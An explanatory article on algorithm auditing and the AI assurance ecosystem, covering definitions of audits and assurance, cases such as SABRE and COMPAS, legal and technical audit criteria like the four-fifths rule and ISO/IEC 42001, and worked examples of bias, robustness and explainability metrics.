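# Algorithm auditing and the AI assurance ecosystem

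## What an algorithm audit is and who takes part in AI assurance

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria. The system might be a program that ranks job applicants, the recommendation feed of a social network or a large language model. The criteria are rules or benchmarks that can come from a statute, a technical standard or a code of ethics. The company or public body being examined is called the auditee. Auditing is part of AI assurance, the wider work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Developers usually treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets, so people who buy these systems, regulate them or are affected by their decisions have to rely on someone else's inspection.

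### A definition in four activities

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to survey the whole field. Its 22 authors came from universities, companies and British public bodies, and it circulated as a preprint in 2021 before appearing in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2024. The paper defines algorithm auditing as both the study and the practice of checking that an algorithm is safe, legal and ethical, monitoring it, and vouching for it to others. It divides the work into four activities. Development means building the system and documenting how it works. Assessment means evaluating its behaviour and capabilities. Mitigation means repairing or improving its results, after which the auditor assesses it again. Assurance, as the paper uses the term, means declaring that the system conforms to standards, practices or regulations set in advance.

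The preprint *Towards Algorithm Auditing* was concerned with companies as much as the public. Its abstract opens with the money that firms had lost through their algorithms, citing $34.69 billion in fines for Volkswagen over its emissions scandal and about $450 million lost in the glitch that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital. By 2024 the abstract instead cited a Google photo classifier that labelled a black couple as gorillas and a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages. The paper's stated aim was still to survey what an auditor needs to cover and to start a debate.

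The definition is broad. An accountant would recognise assessment and assurance as an auditor's work, but development and mitigation fall mostly to the auditee. The survey nonetheless assumes that the auditor will recommend repairs, and an auditor who then declares the repaired system sound is partly judging their own advice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes rules against selling other services to auditees in its list of possible safeguards. Koshiyama and colleagues point out that the final declaration covers only the framework the auditor applied, so a hiring tool could pass a bias audit and still break privacy law.

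### Neighbouring terms

Writers on AI policy use several terms for this kind of work almost interchangeably. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warned that auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) risk losing their meaning. The terms can still have distinct meanings. An evaluation measures something about a system, such as how often it misreads a CV. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the measurement with a criterion and reports a verdict. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires that verdict, such as a pass or a fail, because the people relying on an audit need to know how to act on it. Organisations mostly carry out impact assessments themselves, usually before release, to identify whom a system might harm and how. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body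 that a system, a company's management process or even an individual engineer meets a named standard.

"Assurance" is the most confusing term, because some authors treat it as part of auditing and others treat auditing as part of it. Koshiyama and colleagues use it for the last step of an audit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University do the same in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They say an audit checks a system's outcomes after release for failures to comply, while assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and tries to improve it. They concede that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. The wider sense of assurance is more useful because it covers a supplier's own test results as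 well as an outsider's verdict.

These disagreements over terms have practical consequences. Bogen observes that some people who call for audits want companies to show that they have set up the risk management the law requires, while others want measurements of unequal outcomes that could later support a civil rights case. These two goals require different methods and evidence, and a legislator who writes only "audit" into a bill may satisfy neither group.

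Authors also differ over who counts as independent. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call an audit second-party when the developer hires a contractor to do it, such as a big accounting firm. They reserve "third party" for people with no contract with the developer, such as regulators, journalists, academics and campaign groups. Kim and colleagues require only that the assessors come from outside the team designing, developing and deploying the system, which read literally would include a colleague from another department. The UK government calls commercial assurance firms third-party providers even though their clients pay them. The workable definition, between these extremes, is that a third-party audit is done by someone independent of both the developer and the user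 of the system. Whether a fee destroys that independence depends on the particular arrangement.

### From airline screens to a new industry

Concern about biased algorithms predates the term "algorithm audit". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes an early case, SABRE, the reservation computer that American Airlines developed with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use its terminals to book seats on most airlines. Employees at American learned that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it was not the best one. A group in the company, which called its work "screen science", could therefore favour American by choosing ranking criteria that suited its own flights. This was valuable because such systems were so widely used. *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a report by the US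 congressional audit office (GAO), found that in many cities a single system, usually American's or United's, accounted for over 70 per cent of booked revenue.

Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, required every reservation system to give anyone who asked its current ranking criteria and the weight of each. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let the last of the rules, including the ban on biased displays, expire that July, mainly because US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.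 The SABRE affair can only loosely be called an audit, because nobody had examined the rankings against criteria fixed in advance. A regulator set the criteria and created the right to see the ranking rules only afterwards.

The word "audit" came to the field through social science. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, "Emily" or "Lakisha", and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the same method on internet platforms. Auditors in this tradition work from outside and without the auditee's consent, whereas the compliance audit that Koshiyama and colleagues describe borrows from finance and usually needs the auditee's cooperation. Much of the confusion over terms arises because both are called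 audits.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, produced the most debated audit by an outsider. In 2016 its reporters examined COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind it, kept the calculations secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the scores without them. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and kept only the people the county had scored before trial. They then matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years.

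Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score, so by that measure the score treated the two groups very differently. But among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants did reoffend, so a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in the data files that ProPublica had built and many other researchers had reused. Correct data would not have ended the dispute, because nobody had specified beforehand which of the two comparisons a fair score has to pass. Whether the analysis was an audit at all also depends on the definition. Hartmann and colleagues would count it as a third-party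 audit, while *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access to the system, which the reporters never had.

Tech Brew (2020) reported that in October 2020 Google still had too little data to show how often people searched for "algorithmic auditing". In a preprint the following year, Koshiyama, Kazim and their co-authors predicted that governments, business and society would come to require algorithm audits as they require financial ones, and that a new industry would emerge to supply them. In the 2024 version, they predict exponential growth over the coming decade.

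The people who predicted a large market were selling into it, so they had a commercial interest in being right. *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022), a shorter version of the survey for a computing magazine, lists Koshiyama and Kazim under University College London and Holistic AI Inc. They founded the company in 2020, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) still names them as its joint chief executives and audits as one of its services. In a September 2023 case study on the UK government's website, Holistic AI described its audits as a sequence of triage, assessment, mitigation and assurance, which is almost the same as the survey's scheme. Unilever is listed among the survey's affiliations and is also a client of the company. These ties do not make the survey's definitions wrong.

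How much AI assurance has grown since then depends on what one counts. The UK government estimated that the British AI assurance market had over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, with independent third-party firms making up a relatively small part of it. American trade associations told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on audit standards. The associations were objecting to a related bill, and they meant only auditors bound by common procedures and professional rules, of whom there are indeed few.

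### One hiring tool and the parties around it

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. The developer knows the most about the tool because it chose the training data and what the model should predict, and it can run its own tests before anyone else sees the product. But only the retailer knows who applied, for which jobs, and what score applicants need to get an interview. Changing that cut-off can change the share of women or older people who get through, even if the software stays the same. An audit of the developer alone would therefore miss part of what happens to applicants.

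Either company may hire an auditor. The auditor asks for records of scores and outcomes and compares the groups, often using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. Someone must still decide whether 0.75 is acceptable, which groups to compare, and what to do about applicants who did not state their sex. If an auditor makes these decisions alone, nobody can compare the results with another auditor's.

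Standards bodies publish common methods and requirements. Some also sell tests. The British Standards Institution, for example, runs a commercial service that tests algorithms and datasets and bases its bias measurements on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027. Accreditors check that the organisations doing the testing and certifying are competent and impartial, but do not assess the hiring tool itself. In Britain, this is the role of the national accreditation service, UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems.

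A regulator can make the audit compulsory and punish an employer who skips it. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An insurer might encourage audits by charging the retailer less for cover against discrimination claims if an auditor has passed the tool. Koshiyama and colleagues predicted a significant market in such policies, with premiums that depend on the risks of each system.

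Applicants have the least say in this process, though most of it is done on their behalf. A rejected candidate sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the tool scores women lower in general, a pattern that shows only across many applications. She also neither chooses the auditor nor pays for the report. Kim and colleagues say that an assurance process should involve affected communities. Without that involvement, her best hope may be a journalist or researcher who sends in matched applications, as in the audit studies, or obtains the records, as ProPublica did.

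A legislature can order the retailer to commission an audit and give the auditor a right to the records, but the auditing standards and qualified auditors have to come from elsewhere. A 2026 Illinois bill on the most advanced AI developers required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which presupposes that such standards exist for AI and that auditors know how to apply them. The UK government found that companies withhold information partly because nobody has worked out what an assurance provider needs to see, and it has asked a group of industry and professional bodies to map this. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) found similar problems in other fields, where auditors have struggled to get access, worked to vague performance standards and depended on the companies they were judging. In California, several bills with independent audit requirements had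 come before the legislature by July 2026, but none had become law with the requirement intact. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this to the lack of a framework for audits, not to a lack of interest in them. Such a framework would settle who may conduct audits, what standards they must apply and how to keep them independent, competent and accountable.

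## The legal, ethical and technical criteria an audit applies

An auditor who picks the criteria after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. The dispute over the COMPAS scores dragged on because there was no agreed test. Bogen advises evaluators to decide which results they would accept, or which would worry them, before running a test. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that the designer could also write down in advance what the algorithm is supposed to do, so that others could later judge it against that description.

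Fixing the criteria early also lets the auditee know what it has to achieve and lets another auditor repeat the work. But the criteria can still be poor. A company could promise in advance to reject no more than 90 per cent of female applicants, and keeping that promise would not show that it treated them fairly.

### What makes criteria usable

Like AI auditors, accountants vouch for some things that have no agreed unit of measurement, such as a company's contribution to sustainable development, and they faced this problem first. Their international standard for such work is ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

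Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable to the report's users. Relevant criteria produce findings that help those users make decisions. Complete criteria omit nothing likely to change those decisions, so a bias audit that compared men with women but ignored race would be incomplete if its readers cared about both. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent measurements in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria do not bias the result, as they would if a vendor tested only the groups its tool treats well.

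Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as audit criteria. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of a vendor's claim that a system is fair, which nobody can audit. An auditor can check a claim that the system selects people from different groups at similar rates, if the claim comes with a tolerance and a method of measurement. Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that sells audits under ISAE 3000, so he has an interest in the standard's success, but his example holds under any standard.

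The source of the criteria affects how much work the auditor has to do. If a law prescribes them, or a recognised expert body has issued them through a transparent process, the auditor can normally presume that they are suitable. The IAASB calls these "established criteria". If the criteria were written for one particular audit, the auditor has to assess whether they are suitable. According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing are still of this second kind.

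Reliability is also harder to achieve with AI than with financial accounts. A chatbot that interviews job applicants may respond differently when given the same answers twice, so a usable criterion has to specify how many conversations the auditor should sample and how much variation is acceptable. Brown says the profession has not settled such questions.

### From "do not discriminate" to a pass mark

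Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before an auditor can test the retailer's hiring tool from the previous section against this duty, somebody has to express the duty as a number.

An audit starts with the legal question of what "discriminate" means. The employment law firm Ogletree distinguishes two theories under Title VII. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice falls more harshly on one group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. A comparison of selection rates bears most directly on disparate impact, though data can also serve as evidence of intent.

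The auditor next chooses which practice to examine and which groups to compare. The audit could examine who gets an interview or who gets the job, and could include or exclude people who did not finish the application. Title VII lists the protected characteristics but does not specify whether an auditor should test black women separately from black people and women in general. There is an ethical reason to do so, since it may reveal a harm that the broader comparisons hide, but the smaller groups make differences harder to establish statistically.

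The choice of metric is mainly ethical, unless the law specifies one. For a hiring tool, an auditor can use an impact ratio, which compares how often applicants from each group are selected for interview. The auditor could instead compare how often the tool rejects people in each group who would have done the job well. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Using the impact ratio means treating unequal access to interviews as the problem, whereas comparing error rates means accepting unequal access if the tool wrongly rejects good applicants from each group equally often.

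The audit then needs a limit for this number. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most-selected group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The 80 per cent figure is a legal convention rather than a result of statistical theory, and it reflects an ethical judgment about how much inequality should prompt an employer to explain itself. The retailer's selection rates of 40 and 30 per cent give a ratio of 0.75, which is below the limit.

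How well the data support that finding depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 of each, it runs from 0.66 to 0.85. The tool then almost certainly favours men, but the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.8. The whole interval falls below the threshold only with something like 10,000 of each, when it runs from 0.72 to 0.78. An auditor who fails every tool with a measured ratio under 0.8 will sometimes fail one whose true ratio meets the threshold. Demanding near-certainty instead means rarely failing a small employer's tool, because it has too few applicants to provide that evidence. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each error.

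An auditor can report that the tool failed the four-fifths test, but a court decides whether the retailer discriminated. Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Ogletree explains that the guidelines told employers how to show this.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because unequal outcomes could make them liable whatever their likely intent. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the department would instead presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices.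 According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, a group of former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court had long allowed discrimination claims based on unequal outcomes as well as those based on intent.

In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact because that liability comes from the statute, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had pointed out in July. But they are losing the EEOC's way of measuring it. Auditors can still use the 0.8 threshold, but they will find it harder to present as an established criterion and may have to justify it.

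### Passing one test and failing another

A technically sound system can be illegal. The Los Angeles water department made its female employees pay more into the pension fund than men because it correctly predicted that women would live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this practice violated Title VII, which protects individuals from being treated as average members of their sex. A hiring tool that used sex to predict who would resign could also be unlawful, even if its predictions were accurate.

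A lawful system can be unfair. Title VII does not cover social class, so a tool that marked down applicants for having attended an unfashionable school might break no federal discrimination law, as long as attendance at those schools did not also differ by race or another protected characteristic. Many people would still call the tool unfair, but auditors who applied only legal criteria would have nothing to report.

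Meeting one standard can mean breaching another. The retailer could raise its impact ratio to 0.8 by lowering the cut-off score for women alone, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs by sex or race. New Haven faced a related problem when black and Hispanic firefighters passed its promotion exams at about half the rate of white candidates. The city threw out the results, partly for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

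Technical criteria can also conflict. Koshiyama and colleagues note that correcting a measured bias may reduce accuracy, that making a model easier to explain may affect its performance and privacy, and that stronger privacy may make it harder to assess which people a system disadvantages. The retailer, for example, cannot compare its tool's results across ethnic groups if it has never recorded or estimated anyone's ethnicity.

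Koshiyama and colleagues caution that an audit covers only its own framework, but readers can easily miss this when a vendor displays the verdict as a badge on its website. The accounting firm PwC told the US government that an audit report should name its framework and the scope of the work. Its comment is recorded in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to examine that part, but the report may have to make clear that it does not cover the whole.

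Some risks fall outside every framework because nobody has thought of them yet. Koshiyama and colleagues sort risks into a matrix:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Bias, safety, explainability, accessibility, data protection, audit trails, verification, comprehensibility | Breakdowns; the nature of a hack, such as theft or denial of service |
| **Non-technical** | Governance, oversight, whistleblowing, lack of training, authorisation | Trust, reputation, psychological and social impact, loss of skills |

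They assign the known risks to audits and impact assessments, and propose red-teaming for the unknown ones. This division is loose, because software failure is a known risk but how a particular system will fail is not. Red-teaming also suits some unknown risks better than others. People posing as attackers may well find a way to steal applicants' data, but they are unlikely to discover that recruiters are gradually forgetting how to judge a CV, which would take years of observation. Bogen argues more generally that specific metrics are good at forcing companies to act, but that auditors and legislators should not pursue specificity at the expense of broad exploration, which can reveal harms that nobody had listed.

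### Judging the process or the result

The four-fifths rule is an outcome criterion because it limits how a system affects people. A process criterion concerns what the organisation did, such as whether the retailer assessed the tool's risks before switching it on. Laws differ in which kind they favour. Koshiyama and colleagues observe that the EU's Digital Services Act has auditors assess how online platforms reduce risks, while New York City's Local Law 144 has them measure differences in outcomes between groups.

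An auditor can apply process criteria before the system has harmed anyone, and to harms that are hard to count. Even an error rate can be impossible to measure. The retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot tell how many good candidates the tool turned away. The weakness of process criteria is that a company can hold every required meeting and still release a biased tool. An outcome test may catch the bias, but only for the groups and measure chosen for the test, and only with enough data.

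Brown, whose firm lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 in the Digital Services Act audits, says most of the audits' requirements were procedural and within the abilities of large accounting firms. Criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved were largely missing. Each audit firm had to write its own criteria from the text of the law and internal rules about what was sufficient. Two firms could therefore reach different conclusions about the same platform without either making a mistake, which the IAASB's reliability requirement is meant to prevent.

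The best-known set of process criteria is ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. To comply, an organisation has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, check its own performance and keep improving. An auditor who finds all this in place can conclude that the organisation manages AI as the standard requires, but not that any particular system is accurate or fair.

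The 2023 text is still current. It became a European standard in March 2026, according to a catalogue entry, Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). This does not by itself amount to approval under EU law. Only standards cited in the EU's Official Journal give a presumption of conformity, according to the Irish standards authority's entry, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). The standards meant to give that presumption under the EU's AI Act are behind schedule.

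The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST describes the framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use, and leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate. An auditor can therefore report which recommendations a company follows, such as whether it measures bias at all, but the framework sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

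NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. A claim to follow the framework will soon be ambiguous unless it gives the version number.

Sector rules can supply the limits that these general documents lack. While the Uniform Guidelines were in effect, an auditor could say whether a hiring tool had passed the federal agencies' own test for adverse impact, which is much closer to what an applicant wants to know. But the test does not apply to credit scoring or medical diagnosis, and a regulator can withdraw it. Koshiyama and colleagues favour rules for particular applications, such as NIST's work on facial recognition, but object to treating whole sectors as high-risk. They argue that a simple chatbot for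 booking medical appointments could become too expensive to run merely because it counts as healthcare.

The retailer might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow every NIST recommendation and still interview women at three-quarters of the rate of men.

### Can a checklist settle an ethical question?

One objection to all of these criteria is that fairness depends on the circumstances, and reasonable people disagree about it. A checklist presents one answer as a technical fact, and a developer who has ticked "tested for bias" may stop looking for it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues made a similar argument about European law in 2021. European judges have decided discrimination claims case by case, without a consistent threshold for how large a disparity must be, so engineers cannot simply write the legal test into software.

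Koshiyama and colleagues write that the right balance between accuracy, bias, explainability and privacy depends partly on the values and risk appetite of the organisation using the algorithm. This is little reassurance to a rejected applicant, who may be complaining about those same values.

A common reply is that auditors should disclose the value choices behind their criteria. Without certifying that the tool is ethical, the retailer's auditor can report that the retailer chose 0.8 as its limit, that she compared men with women and left out people who had not stated their sex, and that the ratio was 0.83. A reader who thinks 0.8 is too lenient can then reject the verdict but still use the measurement. Bogen asks auditors to disclose their methods and any assumptions that shaped the work, and the NTIA suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on an audit's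 quality. Disclosure answers the charge that checklists hide ethical judgments, but it does less for people who cannot act on what they read. An applicant who needs the job will probably put up with the retailer's software whatever the report contains.

Affected people could instead help choose the criteria. In professional assurance, the IAASB already considers an audit more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users selected the criteria or helped select them. But the intended users of a hiring audit are usually the employer and the regulator, so applicants get a say only if somebody decides to count them as users too. The NTIA wants auditors to learn how to gather and use the views of affected communities, and Bogen wants audit budgets to pay for meaningful participation.

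Participation is more useful for finding out what to test than for reaching agreement. Applicants may know, for instance, that an automated video interview cuts off people who stammer, which no comparison by sex or race would reveal. But older workers and recent graduates may well want different tests, and whoever runs the process will still have to choose between them.

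## Tests for bias, robustness, explainability and privacy

The auditor then measures the system against the chosen criteria. Koshiyama and colleagues sort the measurements into four risk areas: robustness, bias, explainability and privacy. Researchers devised most of these tests for classifiers, which put each case into one of a few categories, as the retailer's tool does when it marks an applicant for interview or rejection. Employers now also use large language models to read résumés, and some of the tests suit these models much less well.

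### Average and worst-case error

Robustness concerns how often a system goes wrong, both on ordinary cases and when somebody is trying to fool it. The auditor first needs a loss function, L, which puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one counts 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Let x stand for the information about an applicant, f(x) for the tool's prediction and y for the right answer. The expected loss is the average loss over all the cases the tool will ever meet. Nobody has those cases, so the auditor averages over a test set that the developer did not use in training:

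Expected loss ≈ average of L(y, f(x)) over the test set

A tool that misjudges 10 of 100 test applicants has an estimated expected loss of 0.10. This estimate is misleading if the test set does not resemble the real applicants. A tool that did well on shop assistants may do badly when a retailer starts hiring drivers, and applicants for the same job also change over the years. The average can also hide a pattern, such as all ten mistakes concerning people who had taken a career break.

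For the adversarial loss, the auditor defines a set Δ of small changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a word with a synonym. She then searches for the change δ that does the most damage to each prediction:

Adversarial loss ≈ average of the largest L(y, f(x + δ)), for any δ in Δ, over the test set

Suppose the tool judges 90 of the 100 applicants correctly, but a well-chosen synonym would reverse 25 of those correct judgments. Its expected loss is 0.10, and its adversarial loss is 0.35. Adversarial loss matters most where people have a reason to look for weak spots, as job applicants do.

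The adversarial figure depends on what the auditor put in Δ. If she tried only synonyms, it does not cover invisible text. Her search may also miss damaging changes in Δ, so the measured figure is a lower limit on the true one. Formal verification can prove mathematically that no change in Δ will reverse a given prediction. Koshiyama and colleagues list complete methods, which always determine whether such a change exists but can be very slow for large models, and incomplete methods, which are faster but sometimes fail to find a proof even when no such change exists.

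### One set of applicants, several verdicts on bias

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and group fairness means making some statistic equal across groups. Most standard metrics measure group fairness and need only simple arithmetic.

Suppose the retailer's tool selects 50 of 200 applicants in group A and 36 of 200 in group B, so the selection rates are 25 and 18 per cent. The impact ratio divides one rate by the other, and the statistical parity difference subtracts them:

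Impact ratio = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72

Statistical parity difference = 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07

The minus sign means group B does worse. Some authors subtract in the other order, which only flips the sign. The ratio is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so an auditor using it would fail the tool. But the difference of −0.07 is within the ±0.1 band that Koshiyama and colleagues use in one example, so an auditor using that measure would pass it.

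The ratio of selection rates and the difference between them can disagree because only the ratio measures the gap relative to how many people the tool selects. If the tool selected 5 per cent of group A and 1 per cent of group B, applicants in A would be five times as likely to be selected, but the difference would be only −0.04, within the accepted band. With rates of 90 and 75 per cent, the difference of −0.15 would fall outside the band, while the ratio of 0.83 would pass. Most jobs attract far more applicants than the employer can interview, so selection rates are low and a fixed band for the difference tends to be lenient in hiring.

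The gap in selection rates is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the tool treated both groups alike, its selection rate would be about 86 in 400, or 21.5 per cent, and the difference between two groups of 200 would have a standard error of about 0.041. The observed gap is about 1.7 times that (z ≈ 1.7), short of the required 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

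None of these calculations takes account of who could do the job. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that an algorithm can achieve equal selection rates without responding to any data at all, as it would if it picked applicants by lottery. Suppose, then, that the auditor finds out who was qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 100 | 32 of 80 |
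| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 100 | 4 of 120 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, which is 0.40 in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, 0.10 in A and 0.033 in B. The average odds difference combines them:

Average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR in B − FPR in A) + (TPR in B − TPR in A)] = ½ × [(0.033 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.40)] ≈ −0.03

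By this measure the tool looks close to fair. The result has changed because the true positive rate compares only qualified applicants, not everyone who applied. Half of group A was qualified but only 40 per cent of group B, which accounts for part of the gap in selection rates. Whether that makes the gap acceptable depends on why a smaller share of group B counted as qualified. If the retailer's definition of "qualified" is unfair, the tool will reproduce that unfairness even if its true positive rates are equal.

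The average odds difference is also flawed because opposite errors cancel out. If group B had a true positive rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.20, the result would be zero, even though the tool would be much worse at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones in B. An auditor should therefore report the two rates separately. Calculating them requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and the retailer usually does not know this.

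### Why the fairness measures cannot all hold

Another common measure is predictive parity, which requires the share of selected people who are qualified to be the same in each group. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). In the example, it is 40 out of 50, or 0.80, in group A and 32 out of 36, or 0.89, in group B.

The retailer could equalise the PPVs by selecting four more unqualified applicants from group B. The PPV in B would then be 32 out of 40, also 0.80. These four errors would also raise the selection rate in B to 20 per cent and the impact ratio to 0.80, so the tool would now pass the four-fifths test. But the false positive rate in B would be 8 in 120, or 0.067, still below the 0.10 in group A.

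Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that this is unavoidable. If p is the base rate, here the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, then in every group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.067 for the altered group B. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

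The result holds when base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, as long as the tool selects at least some qualified people. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) describes the exception, a perfect predictor. It makes no errors in any group, so its error rates and predictive values are equal whatever the base rates. It would still not equalise selection rates. In the example it would select 100 people from group A and 80 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80 and a parity difference of −0.10, each exactly at its limit.

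*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a similar result for scores. Suppose a score of 70 must mean a 70 per cent chance of being qualified in both groups. Then the average score among qualified people and the average score among unqualified people cannot both be equal across groups, unless the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect.

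This explains much of the COMPAS dispute. Recorded reoffending differed between black and white defendants, so a score that corresponded to roughly the same risk in both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. Better data or a better algorithm could have narrowed the conflict, but only perfect prediction could have removed it.

The theorem rules out only some combinations of fairness metrics, so it does not show that "fairness is impossible". As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, equal true positive rates and predictive parity are compatible even with unequal base rates, if the auditor tolerates different false positive rates. The altered hiring tool is an example. There are also reasons not to insist on equal false positive rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that false positive rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, not only on how well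 the algorithm works. In its data on criminal defendants, making the predictions for black defendants worse lowered their false positive rate, and the rates became equal only when those predictions were barely better than random. An auditor who demanded equal false positive rates could therefore reward a developer for making its tool less accurate.

### Finding out what a model relies on

An explanation can help a rejected applicant contest a decision and help a developer find a fault. Some models, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough to understand by reading them. For more complicated ones, auditors apply a separate technique to the finished model. The resulting explanation can be global, describing the model's general behaviour, or local, describing a single decision. American credit agencies have long had to provide local explanations, which usually list at most four reasons.

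Permutation importance is a global technique. The auditor takes one variable, say years of experience, and shuffles its values among the applicants in the test set, so that each person gets somebody else's. She runs the model again and measures how much worse it does:

Importance of a variable = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the shuffled data

If accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.62, the importance of experience is 0.08. She repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results, because a single shuffle may give an unusual result by chance.

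Koshiyama and colleagues also use the method to look for sources of bias, by measuring the change in a bias metric instead of accuracy. Their example is a mortgage model that did not have sex as an input. Breaking down importance by sex showed that the applicant's income mattered considerably more for women than for men, which an auditor would have missed by checking only the list of inputs.

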